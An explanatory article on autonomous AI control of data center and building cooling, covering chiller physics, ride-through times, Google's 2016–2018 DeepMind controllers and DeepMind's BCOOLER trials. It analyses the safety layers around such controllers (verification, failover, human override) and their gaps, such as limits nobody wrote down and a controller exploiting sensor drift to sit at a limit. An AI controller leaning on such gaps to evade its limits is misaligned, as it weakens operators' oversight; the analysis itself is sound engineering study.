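# Autonomous AI control of data center cooling and facility operations

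## How a data center is cooled, controlled and staffed

Under autonomous AI control, machine-learning software sets a cooling plant's temperatures and flow rates and chooses which machines run, without a person approving each change. Google began to work this way in 2018; before then, its operators carried out the software's recommendations themselves. Data centers need cooling around the clock because essentially all the electricity that computers draw turns into heat, and a hall full of servers can overheat within minutes of losing its cooling. Automatic controls usually keep the plant working. When they fail, facility staff have to find the fault and restart the plant, but they may get less practice at running it as the software does more of the daily work.

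### From the chip to the outdoor air

In an air-cooled hall, server fans draw cool air over the chips and blow it out hot. A computer room air handler (a large fan unit with a coil of cold water inside) takes in the hot air, cools it and returns it to the servers. Pumps carry the warmed water to the chiller plant, which consists of the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that make cold water for the building and reject its heat outdoors. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that moves heat from the chilled-water loop into a separate loop of condenser water. The condenser water gives up the heat in a cooling tower, partly by evaporating. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains that a plant needs a chiller when the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that evaporation can reach, is not much below the temperature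 of the warm water. In colder weather, the tower can cool the water without the chiller.

Air carries little heat for its volume, which limits how much computing it can cool. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) gives 7 to 10 kilowatts for traditional air-cooled racks and 30 to more than 100 for AI racks. *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz and Ye, 2026), written for the data center operator Equinix, cites more than 200 kilowatts. Racks like these mostly use direct-to-chip cooling, in which liquid runs through metal cold plates fixed to the processors. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) circulates that liquid. It contains pumps, filters, sensors and a plate heat exchanger, where the coolant passes its heat to the building's water without mixing with it. From there the heat takes the same route outdoors as before. Fans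 still cool the lower-power parts of each server, so a liquid-cooled hall depends on both air and liquid.

The temperature of the building's cooling water determines which machines the plant needs. The standard classes for liquid cooling run from 17 °C to 45 °C and above, and water at the warm end can often release its heat outdoors without a chiller. A dry cooler, essentially a large radiator with fans, does this without evaporating water. Meta pairs dry coolers with the closed liquid loops in its newer AI data centers. When Ko and colleagues simulated a mid-sized data center, a warm-water design used 37.9% less total energy than an air-cooled one. Another advantage of a plant without chillers is that it has none to restart after a power cut, though its pumps and fans still need electricity.

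Designers also install spare machines. If a hall needs N chillers at full load, N+1 means installing one extra and N+2 means installing two. A hall that needs four chillers has five under N+1, enough to cover one breakdown. Under N+2 it has six, so one can break down while another is out for maintenance. CDUs are typically installed as N+1, according to Sty in *Designing for AI Workloads*, and Schulz and Ye also describe spare pumps and spare power connections inside a single CDU. Spares help when machines fail one at a time, but a power dip that trips every chiller, or a wrong command that reaches them all, disables the spares too.

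### Feedback loops, rules and setpoints

Most of this equipment ran automatically long before anyone applied AI to it. At the bottom of the control system are feedback loops, each with one job, such as keeping the air that leaves a cooling coil at 20 °C. That target is the setpoint. Pertzborn and Veronica (2021), in *Baseline Control Systems in the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divide such a loop into four parts: the process itself, a measurement of it, a controller that compares the measurement with the setpoint, and an actuator, such as a valve, that carries out the controller's decision. The usual controller is a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, which computes its output $u$ from the error $e$, the gap between measurement and setpoint:

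$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The proportional term responds more strongly the larger the gap. On its own, it can leave the temperature at a constant distance from the target, so the integral term adds up the error over time and closes the remaining gap. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, but cooling engineers usually leave it out because it is so sensitive to sensor noise. Engineers have to tune the constants for each loop. The temperature overshoots and oscillates if the proportional constant $K_p$ is too high, while a value that is too low makes the loop stable but slow. Pertzborn and Veronica tune a loop on the running equipment by raising $K_p$ until the signal oscillates, lowering it until the oscillation stops, and then slowly introducing the integral term.

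In most large buildings, the building management system (BMS) chooses the setpoints for the PID loops and decides how many chillers should run, since a PID loop can do neither. The BMS is an on-site computer system that reads the sensors and commands the equipment. It follows a sequence of operations, a set of fixed rules that engineers write in advance. For example, a rule in Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Chiller energy optimization systems versus building automation systems* starts the next chiller if demand exceeds 90% of the running chillers' capacity, or if the supply water stays above its setpoint for five minutes. Rules can also change setpoints. One in the benchmark *LC-Opt* (2025) raises a CDU's coolant setpoint by 0.1 °C every few minutes to save energy and lowers it by 0.3 °C for each request for more cooling, keeping it between 18 and 30 °C.

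Control loops and rules together can handle a good deal of change without human intervention. *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes how a building's cooling system responds to a rise in heat. The air warms, so valves open and more chilled water flows. Warmer water returns to the chillers, which work harder and put more heat into the condenser loop, so the tower fans speed up. When the running chillers can no longer keep up, another one starts.

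Supervisory control means choosing setpoints and deciding which machines run, and AI cooling systems take over this layer. It is hard to do well because conditions that suit one machine can make another less efficient. In Pertzborn and Veronica's example, an air handler may perform best on water at 1.7 °C, while the chiller runs more efficiently making it at 12.8 °C. The best compromise shifts with the weather, the load and the age of the equipment, and Luo and colleagues argue that no one can easily write fixed rules that come close to it in all conditions. AI could in principle also be applied to the PID loops themselves. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that tune a loop's constants and systems that replace the loop outright. A supervisory system leaves the loops in place, which lets the existing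 controls act as a safeguard. In the trials that Luo and colleagues ran, the BMS checked each proposed action for safety, could alter it before passing it to the equipment, and could switch back to its ordinary rules. Those rules are the local fallback, the on-site control that takes over when the AI is switched off, cut off or rejected.

### Who acts on the AI's choices

The same learned controller can be used in different ways. In an advisory role, it recommends setpoints and an operator decides whether to enter them. This is slow, and operators may skip recommendations when they are busy, but an operator has looked at the state of the plant before each change. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a more limited role, in which the software only monitors and diagnoses while the BMS keeps control.

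Under supervised control, the software sends setpoints directly to the BMS, perhaps every few minutes. Staff on site watch the results and can take over from the AI. Their job is now to notice when something is wrong and step in. Noticing is harder than it sounds when nothing has gone wrong for months.

An unattended site has nobody present to step in. Staff may monitor the plant from a remote operations center, a central room for watching and controlling many sites, and they can change setpoints or restart some machines over the network. They cannot turn a stuck valve, smell a burnt motor or reset a breaker that has no remote connection. A technician has to travel to the site to do those things, and the trip uses up some of the time left before the hall overheats.

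### What a shift does

Most of the work of running a data center's facilities has always been tasks other than choosing setpoints. Google's job advertisement *Data Center Facilities Technician, Mechanical* lists operating and monitoring the power supply and the heating and cooling of air and water, as well as dealing with maintenance and project contractors. Shifts include weekends and holidays. A similar Google advertisement on the job board PowerToFly adds inspection, repair and managing outages to shorten recovery. The listing on Hirebase includes water pumps and water treatment, and one on Techniekwerkt requires experience of high-voltage switching and, preferably, of control rooms and equipment startup. These advertisements show what employers want from recruits, but provide little information about how much time staff spend on each task.

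On a quiet shift, much of this work is planned maintenance and rounds, in which technicians walk through the plant looking for leaks, odd noises and gauge readings that don't match the screen. Alarms, many of them minor, interrupt the work. Switching means opening and closing breakers in a set order, so that a circuit is dead and its load has moved to another supply before anyone works on it. An emergency restart requires all of these skills. Staff have to find out what has tripped and why, make sure power and water flow are back, clear the lockouts that protect the machines, and start pumps and chillers in the right order. They should have an emergency operating procedure (EOP), which gives the written steps for that kind of failure.

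Responding to an emergency is different from choosing routine setpoints. An AI that runs a healthy plant makes small changes within limits that engineers have set, and it can correct a wasteful change a few minutes later. In an emergency, the machines that would carry out its commands may be off, the sensors may be misleading, and someone may have to turn a valve by hand. An AI's record of saving energy is therefore poor evidence that it could bring back a tripped chiller. The same distinction complicates the claim that AI control causes deskilling, the loss of a skill (or the failure to acquire it) because a machine does the work that would exercise it. Where a fixed sequence of operations already chose the setpoints, operators had little daily practice at choosing them before any AI arrived, and they still do the rounds and the switching afterwards. But they may lose a feel for how the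 plant responds, which they need when they have to run it by hand.

### How long a hall lasts without cooling

Ride-through time is how long equipment stays within safe temperatures after cooling stops. Cooling most commonly stops because the power fails. Batteries keep the servers running until the generators start, but chillers and pumps typically have no battery backup, according to ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals. The servers therefore keep producing heat at the full rate while nothing removes it.

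A simple energy balance gives the scale of the problem. If a mass $m$ of air or water with specific heat $c$ absorbs all of a heat load $P$, it warms by $\Delta T$ in the time

$$t = \frac{m\,c\,\Delta T}{P}$$

A hall with 1 megawatt of servers might hold 2,000 cubic meters of air, which weighs about 2,400 kilograms. Air absorbs about 1 kilojoule per kilogram for each degree it warms, so warming the hall's air by 10 °C takes 24 megajoules. The servers give off that much heat in 24 seconds. Water can absorb far more, about 1,260 megajoules for a 50-cubic-meter tank that can warm by 6 °C.

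| Illustrative case | Heat load | Allowed warming | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m³ of air | 1 MW | 10 °C | about 24 seconds |
| 50 m³ chilled-water tank | 1 MW | 6 °C | about 21 minutes |
| The same tank | 5 MW | 6 °C | about 4 minutes |

The tank figures hold only if pumps keep moving the water and the air handlers or CDUs keep passing heat to it. The air figure is too pessimistic because the racks, walls and floor also absorb heat. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a 2013 white paper by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder of the equipment maker Schneider Electric, models a small room of about 280 cubic meters with 400 kilowatts of servers. By the air-only calculation, that room would warm by 10 °C in about eight seconds. With the racks and walls included, it took around five minutes to become unacceptably hot everywhere. Cold water left in the pipes provides roughly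 one to five more minutes of cooling once the pumps are running again, before warm water arrives, according to Engineered Systems' *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off*.

Chillers take longer than that to restart, typically 10 to 15 minutes, or 4 to 5 for newer quick-start models, according to Lin and colleagues, because a chiller has to check its oil, water and compressor before it runs. In their model of a larger 400-kilowatt hall, with a 12-minute restart and no storage tank, the room air peaked at about 41 °C, above the 32 °C limit. A storage tank can provide cooling until the chiller restarts, but the amount of water needed grows faster than the load. With the same number of racks, tripling the power per rack from 4 to 12 kilowatts raised the required water from 4.9 to 26.5 cubic meters, more than five times as much, because the racks could absorb no more heat than before.

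Dense AI racks can overheat much faster when cooling fails. Air-cooled servers have thermal time constants of 5 to 10 minutes, according to ASHRAE's call for research, whereas measurements on liquid-cooled servers found that they began to throttle (slow themselves down to avoid damage) about 30 seconds after the liquid stopped flowing. Those servers were designed for at most 160 watts each, far less than current ones, and ASHRAE wanted the research partly because nobody had published good figures for newer hardware. According to Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026), temperatures can become critical within seconds. The company sells cooling equipment, but its claim is plausible because a cold plate holds very little liquid and takes in a great deal of heat. Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, reports simulations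 by the engineering consultancy Cundall in which a system with neither battery-backed cooling nor buffer tanks exceeded its limits within seconds. Battery power for pumps and fans helped somewhat, but stored chilled water helped most.

In a hall like that, staff cannot act within the first minute, so the equipment has to get through it without them. Even the 5-megawatt example, with its four minutes of stored cold water, has only about as much time as a quick-start chiller needs. That leaves no time for someone to walk to the plant room and find out why the chiller has not started. The one thing staff can do quickly from a keyboard is reduce the computing load. According to the formula, halving the load doubles the time available.

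## Google, 2016 to 2018: from advice to direct control

Google started using machine learning in its data center operations in 2014, the year it bought the AI company DeepMind. In 2016 the two announced a system that recommended settings for the cooling plant, which operators then applied. In 2018 they announced a successor that sends its settings directly to the plant. Most public information about the systems comes from those two announcements, which cover the design fairly well but give the results only as a few percentages that outsiders can't check.

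### The recommendation system

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, explain that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and that a model tuned for one data center may not suit another because each is built differently. DeepMind instead trained an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all predict the same quantity, on the temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints that thousands of sensors had already logged.

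The networks predicted the site's future power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computers:

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{E_{\text{building}}}{E_{\text{computers}}}$$

A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity went to the computers. Anything above 1 is overhead, which includes cooling and electrical losses. A setting could lower PUE by letting the hall get too hot, so DeepMind trained two more ensembles to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, and used them to check that a recommendation would stay within operating limits. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a 2018 paper by Lazic, Lu and colleagues in another group at Google, reports that DeepMind improved PUE by changing the temperature of the water leaving the cooling tower and the setpoints for injecting chilled water.

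Evans and Gao show a typical day of testing at a live data center. PUE fell sharply when the engineers turned the recommendations on, and jumped back up when they turned them off. Operators vetted the recommendations and made the changes, but the graph labels the period with recommendations on "ML Control", which may have helped spread the idea that the software was already running the plant. ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI* described the software as constantly adjusting temperature, pressure and humidity. In the same article, DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman said people build up good intuition over time, but argued that the algorithm had far more data about real conditions.

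Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the advice taught operators to spread the cooling load across more machines instead of fewer. This can save energy because the power a pump or fan needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Two pumps at half speed move about as much water as one at full speed, and in the ideal case they use $2 \times (1/2)^3$, or a quarter, of the power. Whether running more chillers saves energy depends on the load. In data DeepMind later collected from a commercial building, two chillers used more energy than one at a low load and less at a high load.

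The operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. Gamble and Gao don't say how many recommendations there were per shift. The later controller makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, which suggests how much work it would be to enter them all by hand. Software that entered the settings itself would remove that work, but it would also remove the operator's check before each change, so something else would have to do the checking.

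### The five-minute cycle

The 2018 controller runs in the cloud. Every five minutes it takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The controller then picks the combination that should use the least energy while satisfying the safety constraints, and sends it to the data center. The local control system checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

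Gamble and Gao put the number of potential actions in the billions. A plant with only ten settings, each with eight possible values, already has more than a billion combinations. An operator can judge whether one proposed combination looks reasonable, but has no practical way of telling whether it is the best one.

A snapshot every five minutes is frequent enough for ordinary operation, particularly since, according to Luo and colleagues, cooling demand in a Google data center tends to be fairly stable. But during a cooling failure, servers in a dense liquid-cooled hall could overheat between snapshots.

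### Eight safety mechanisms

Google's announcement lists eight mechanisms for keeping the controller within safe limits. In the text, Gamble and Gao explain uncertainty estimation, two-layer verification and the operator's option to switch from AI control to on-site rules. The other four appear only in a graphic, with about a line on each.

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Eliminates actions in which the software has low confidence |
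| Two-layer verification | Checks actions against one set of constraints in the cloud and another on site |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety constraints |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the physical plant |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a "neutral state" if the AI violates the constraints |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
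| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when it leaves AI control |
| Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time, and supersedes any AI action |

Gamble and Gao don't explain how the software calculates its confidence. The algorithm that Luo and colleagues later published, which they describe as similar to Google's, uses an ensemble of networks and treats an action as risky if the networks' predictions for it differ widely. This helps with unfamiliar conditions, but networks trained on the same records can agree and still be wrong.

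In two-layer verification, by contrast, people write the limits. Operators define the constraints that the cloud software uses, and the local system has its own, so a fault in the cloud software shouldn't push the plant outside the limits set on site. If a temperature sensor reads too low, though, a setting could pass both checks while the hall is too warm. Neither check can enforce a limit that nobody thought to include, and Luo and colleagues found in their later trials that building managers could easily recognize unacceptable situations but struggled to list them all in advance.

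Gamble and Gao don't define the "neutral state." It might mean holding the last settings or going back to default ones, and these would have different effects if the computing load rose during the failover.

The human override only switches the plant to its local fallback rules, so nobody has to choose setpoints by hand. That is a sensible response to a bad AI decision, but it helps little if a chiller has tripped and the rules can't restart it. Operators could use the override many times without practicing a manual takeover.

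### Colder water in winter

Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data center operator who had worked extensively with the system, was amazed to see it use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. This was the announcement's only concrete example of something the AI had learned on its own.

He doesn't explain why this saves energy, but Luo and colleagues saw what was probably the same effect in their own trials. Their controller spent more power on the cooling towers to make colder condenser water, and the chillers then saved more than the towers had cost. The smallest amount of work $W$ that a chiller needs to move an amount of heat $Q$ from the chilled water to the condenser water is

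$$W_{\min} = Q\,\frac{T_h - T_c}{T_c}$$

where $T_c$ and $T_h$ are the temperatures of the chilled and condenser water in kelvin. Suppose the chilled water is at 10 °C. With condenser water at 30 °C, the minimum work is about 7.1% of the heat moved. At 20 °C it is about 3.5%, or half as much. Real chillers need several times the theoretical minimum, but they also benefit from a smaller gap. In cold weather the tower can provide 20 °C water cheaply, so a plant that keeps the same condenser setpoint all year misses the saving. Fuenffinger may instead have meant days cold enough to run the plant without a chiller.

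"Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," he added. That is true only if nobody rewrites the rules. Engineers can write a rule that lowers the condenser setpoint as the weather gets colder, so the example is better evidence that the site's existing rules missed savings than that no rule could have captured them. Colder water also carries a risk, because chillers generally have a minimum condenser-water temperature and can trip below it. A controller that keeps lowering the water temperature therefore depends on someone having set that limit correctly.

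### What the savings figures measure

The best-known number from 2016 is a cut of up to 40% in the energy used for cooling. Evans and Gao equate this with a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, which eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) misreported as a 15% cut in overall energy use. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, the overhead is 0.12, and cutting it by 15% lowers the PUE to 1.102. If the computers use the same amount of energy as before, the site's total consumption falls by about 1.6%. That is still a lot of electricity at a large site, but it is roughly a tenth of what eWeek reported.

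The 2018 figures use a different measure, kilowatts per ton, which is the power a plant needs for each unit of cooling it provides. One ton of cooling means removing heat at a rate of about 3.5 kilowatts. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement grew from 12% when autonomous control began to around 30% after nine months. A 30% improvement would lower a plant's power use from 0.60 kilowatts per ton to 0.42.

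Google's own figures of 40% for advice and 30% for direct control measure different things, so they don't establish that direct control saved less. The first is the reduction in total cooling energy at a site where engineers switched the recommendations on and off. The second is the improvement in efficiency per ton over a historical baseline from before AI control. Gamble and Gao don't make clear whether that baseline includes periods when operators were already following the AI's advice. If it does, some of the earlier savings are already included in the baseline. Google also kept the autonomous controller within a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range later.

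The growth in savings from 12% to 30% is also hard to interpret. Gamble and Gao attribute it to more data, and their graph shows the number of training examples rising from about 12 million to more than 80 million between September 2017 and July 2018. They don't define an example, but it must be something other than a five-minute snapshot of a plant, because it would take nearly 800 plants to add that many snapshots in that time. The savings curve is also supposed to be a trailing twelve-month average, but the controller had run for only about nine months, so the early points must rest on much less AI operation than the later ones, and probably on different weather. Savings also grew over time in the trials that Luo and colleagues ran, and they suggested software fixes, autumn weather and better models as possible causes.

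Still, a controller can reasonably be expected to improve once it can act. A plant run by fixed rules tends to do the same thing in the same conditions, so its records show little about how other settings would have worked. Lazic and colleagues tested how much this matters with a separate controller that ran the fans and water valves of the air handlers on a Google server floor. They trained one model on three hours of data in which the software varied the settings at random within safe limits, and another on a week of ordinary operating records. Each model then controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. The first model had 1/56 as much data, but power and water cost about 6.5% less under its control when conditions were close to target. An autonomous controller can collect more of this varied data by trying a wider range of settings, although tighter safety limits will reduce how much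 it collects.

### What remains unknown

Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining how the 2016 system worked. In 2022, Luo and colleagues cited the 2018 announcement as their reference for Google's controller, which suggests that no fuller technical account was available.

As a result, people disagree about whether the controller uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions how to get the most reward over time. The main alternative is predictive control, in which software forecasts the effects of the available actions, chooses the best one and repeats this with fresh measurements. Gamble and Gao's description could fit either. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count Google's data centers as a confirmed case without a public primary source showing that they use reinforcement learning. Luo and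 colleagues come close to providing one, since many of them worked at DeepMind or Google and they call their own, similar algorithm reinforcement learning. But the two algorithms may differ, and researchers use the terms loosely. Lazic and colleagues, for example, apply both labels to their server-floor controller.

It matters more to an operator whether the software experiments than what it is called. The algorithm Luo and colleagues describe sometimes chooses an action partly because its outcome is uncertain, to learn from it. According to Google's graphic, only high-confidence actions reach the plant, which seems to leave little room for such experiments. It isn't clear how the data center version combines the two.

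It is also unclear how widely Google deployed the system. In 2016, Evans and Gao described a test at one live data center and plans for a wider rollout. In 2018, Gamble and Gao wrote of "multiple" data centers without naming or counting them. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that DeepMind's networks ran across Google's "global data centre fleet" from 2016, a much broader claim than either announcement made, and does not clearly distinguish advice from control.

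Gamble and Gao don't give the controller's operating record, which is the biggest gap for anyone interested in how the operators' work changed. They don't report how often operators left AI control, how often the local system rejected an instruction or how often the automatic failover ran. Readers therefore can't tell whether staff used the override every week or never. Gamble and Gao also describe no drills for returning to the on-site rules or for running the plant by hand if those rules fail too.

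## DeepMind's trials in two commercial buildings: how a learned controller chooses its settings

Google has published little about the algorithm that controls its data centers, but DeepMind has described in detail a version that Luo and colleagues adapted for ordinary buildings. The team tested it on two chiller plants in partnership with Trane, a company that provides building management systems. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus. The other served a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

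The new controller, BCOOLER, had more to manage than Google's because it ran several chillers and a building's demand for cooling changes with the number of people inside. But mistakes mattered less. Water that is slightly too warm for an hour makes a building's occupants uncomfortable, whereas it may force a server hall to shut down. Luo and colleagues could therefore accept small breaches of some limits. Their trials are good evidence of how such software works and what human work it requires, but weaker evidence of how safe it would be in a data center.

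### The controller's task

Every five minutes, BCOOLER takes 50 sensor readings, called observations, and chooses 12 settings, called actions. At one of the sites, the actions included a water temperature for each of three chillers (between 40 and 52 °F), the flow of condenser water, and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run. The reward is minus the energy the plant uses in those five minutes, so the highest reward goes to the lowest energy use. Luo and colleagues write the task as a constrained optimization problem:

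$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y, \quad c_s(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the method of choosing actions from observations, and $r_t$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ can give later rewards less weight, but Luo and colleagues set it to 1 and looked 15 minutes ahead.

The two conditions on the right are the limits. The 59 action constraints restrict the settings $a_t$ themselves, for example by capping a chiller's setpoint. The 24 observation constraints restrict later sensor readings. For example, $c_s$ might be the highest supply-water temperature over the next 15 minutes, and $u$ the maximum the building manager allows.

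### From 100,000 candidates to one

The controller compares settings by predicting the effects of each with an ensemble of ten neural networks. Each network takes the 50 observations and 12 proposed actions and makes 25 predictions. One is the average power over the next 15 minutes, and the other 24 are the highest or lowest values that the constrained readings will reach. The networks have the same design but start from different random weights and are trained on the data in a different order, so their predictions tend to differ most where there is little data. The controller uses the average $\mu$ of the ten predictions as its estimate and their standard deviation $\sigma$ as its uncertainty. It retrains the networks every day.

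The controller has to decide within a minute, which is too little time to try every combination of settings. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations. The software therefore builds its candidates one setting at a time and drops any that break an action constraint. This leaves about 100,000 candidates, mostly close to the current settings, and the networks score all of them.

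It first discards every candidate for which

$$\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c > u$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the estimate and uncertainty for a constrained reading, and $\alpha$ is the weight on uncertainty, which Luo and colleagues set to 1. About 95% of the time it then "exploits", which means choosing the candidate with the lowest $\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ stands for energy use. The other 5% of the time it explores by choosing at random, with better odds for candidates that have a low $\mu_E - \alpha\sigma_E$. At 288 decisions a day, this works out at about 14 experiments.

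Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) and three candidates remain. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Candidate | Power (kW) | Highest water temperature (°F) | Temperature plus uncertainty | Power plus uncertainty | Power minus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 45.3 (rejected) | – | – |
| B | 520 ± 40 | 44.0 ± 0.5 | 44.5 | 560 | 480 |
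| C | 540 ± 5 | 43.5 ± 0.3 | 43.8 | 545 | 535 |

The controller rejects A, which has the lowest predicted power, because it might exceed the temperature limit. When exploiting, it picks C because C's 545 is less than B's 560, even though C's predicted power is 20 kW higher. When exploring, it picks B, since B's 480 is less than C's 535. If B does use about 520 kW, the networks' predictions for B should move closer together after retraining. Once B's uncertainty falls below 25 kW, the controller will pick B when exploiting too.

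The temperature filter also applies to experiments, so the controller may waste energy on an experiment but will not deliberately exceed the limits. But an operator watching the screen would have trouble telling an experiment from a mistake.

### Why limits on future readings can't be guaranteed

The controller can guarantee an action constraint because it chooses the value itself. A sensor's reading in 15 minutes also depends on the weather, the people in the building and the condition of the machines, so BCOOLER satisfies the observation constraints only if its predictions are right. Adding one standard deviation provides only a small margin. If the prediction errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, a candidate that only just passes the filter would still break the limit about 16% of the time.

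BCOOLER satisfied its observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the plant's ordinary rules did. Both sometimes violated these constraints, partly because people had set some of them too tight.

A stronger guarantee requires more knowledge of the plant. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, start from a policy that people already trust, such as the fixed rules in a cooling system. They then guarantee that the learned policy's total cost $J_h$ after any number of steps $h$ satisfies

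$$J_h \le (1+\lambda)\,J_h^{\dagger} + h\,b$$

where $J_h^{\dagger}$ is what the trusted policy would have cost, and $\lambda$ and $b$ set how much worse the learned policy may do. The proof assumes known bounds on how strongly the system responds to a change in settings, and in a cooling plant someone would have to supply them. It also limits a running total. If the cost were degrees above a temperature limit, the allowance could build up over a quiet week and permit one large excursion at the end. Yang and colleagues use data center cooling as a motivating example, but they tested the method on scheduling computing work to reduce carbon emissions.

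Luo and colleagues relied on returning control to each plant's rule-based sequence of operations. These rules ran the plant by default until a building management system (BMS) operator flipped a switch to let the AI, BCOOLER, take over. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by too much or couldn't find an allowed action. DeepMind's team or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off if they were uncomfortable with what it was doing, and Trane then had to flip the switch by hand to restart it.

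### What the trials measured

BCOOLER and the ordinary rules controlled each plant on alternate days, so both ran in similar weather and under the same weekly pattern of demand. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover because the previous controller's settings still affected the plant. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time the plant spent in it. This is a much fairer comparison than Google's before-and-after figures for its data centers.

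Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. Trane had already tuned the rules while preparing the plants for the trial. That tuning alone would have saved some energy, so the savings over an average plant might have been larger.

The savings were smaller when the weather was hot and the load was high. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because the controller has few settings to choose from when a plant is near its maximum capacity. If the same is true of data centers, AI control will help least on hot afternoons, when the plant has the least spare capacity.

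A hand-written rule also decided how many chillers to run, one of the most important choices. Each chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, to protect the machines, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The order in which chillers took turns was even harder to handle because it changes only every few weeks, so the team left it out of the AI's control. The savings therefore came from both learned software and human rules. Luo and colleagues couldn't tell how much each part contributed, because each comparison would have needed another long trial.

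### A model that predicted well and was useless

Early on, the networks predicted energy use accurately but made almost no use of the proposed actions. The plant's fixed rules had rarely varied the settings, so a network could do well on the historical data from the weather and load alone. Such a network was no help in deciding which settings to change. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds a related gap in the wider literature, where researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves.

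The DeepMind team found the problem by testing the networks against what engineers knew. For example, they took a moment when the chillers were set to 42 °F and had the networks predict how energy use would change if the setpoint moved by half a degree. They did the same with the number of running chillers, because engineers knew that running too many at a low load wastes energy. They eventually collected a few dozen such relationships, and a model's score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy it.

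To fix the problem, the team removed most of the inputs that let the networks make predictions without using the actions. This cut the 176 available readings to 50 and made average accuracy somewhat worse, which the team accepted. The networks still didn't learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, so the team stopped training on records from the rule-based controller and used only data from BCOOLER's own operation. This left about a tenth as much data, but the settings in it varied more.

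Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, had much the same problem in a project on hotel cooling. Their first controller trained on a model built from a hotel's records, in which hot rooms and open valves usually appear together because the existing controls open the valve when a room gets hot. For some units, the model reproduced that pattern and failed to capture that opening a valve cools the room. An average error score would not reveal this mistake, even though an operator would find it absurd.

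### Drifting sensors and missing commands

Temperature sensors drift over time. At one point, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. Setting the chiller to 45 °F therefore brought the main reading to 43 °F, colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to 45 °F, exactly at the limit.

This saved energy, but it relied on the main sensor being right. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor during routine maintenance, a 47 °F setpoint would produce 47 °F water, above the 45 °F limit, until the controller adjusted. Luo and colleagues saw readings jump after a recalibration, but they don't report that it caused a breach. The 47 °F setpoint also looks like an error to staff supervising the plant. They might lower it if they didn't know about the drift, or miss a real fault if they had grown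 used to odd settings.

Learned controllers also depend on an accurate record of what the plant did. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Residential HVAC* (2025) describes commands that never reached a home's thermostat because of a communication fault. If the software records such a command as carried out, it learns from an event that never happened. Reading the setting back from the device before using the data prevents this error. In a chiller plant, a technician who moves a valve by hand could create the same false record unless a sensor reports the valve's position.

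### Limits that managers knew but couldn't write down

The building managers struggled to list every unacceptable situation in advance, partly because nobody had asked them to before. They had relied on tacit knowledge, which people use reliably without being able to state it in full.

Some of the limits were complicated even once someone had worked them out. One amounted to

$$t \le \min(h,\; 3 + m)$$

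where $t$ is a measured temperature, $h$ is a ceiling, and $m$ slides between two values as another quantity changes. The full formula for $m$ combined several sensor readings with values that the manager had chosen and might change later. An engineer can explain this in a sentence, but a small mistake in the formula might go unnoticed until the conditions that expose it occur.

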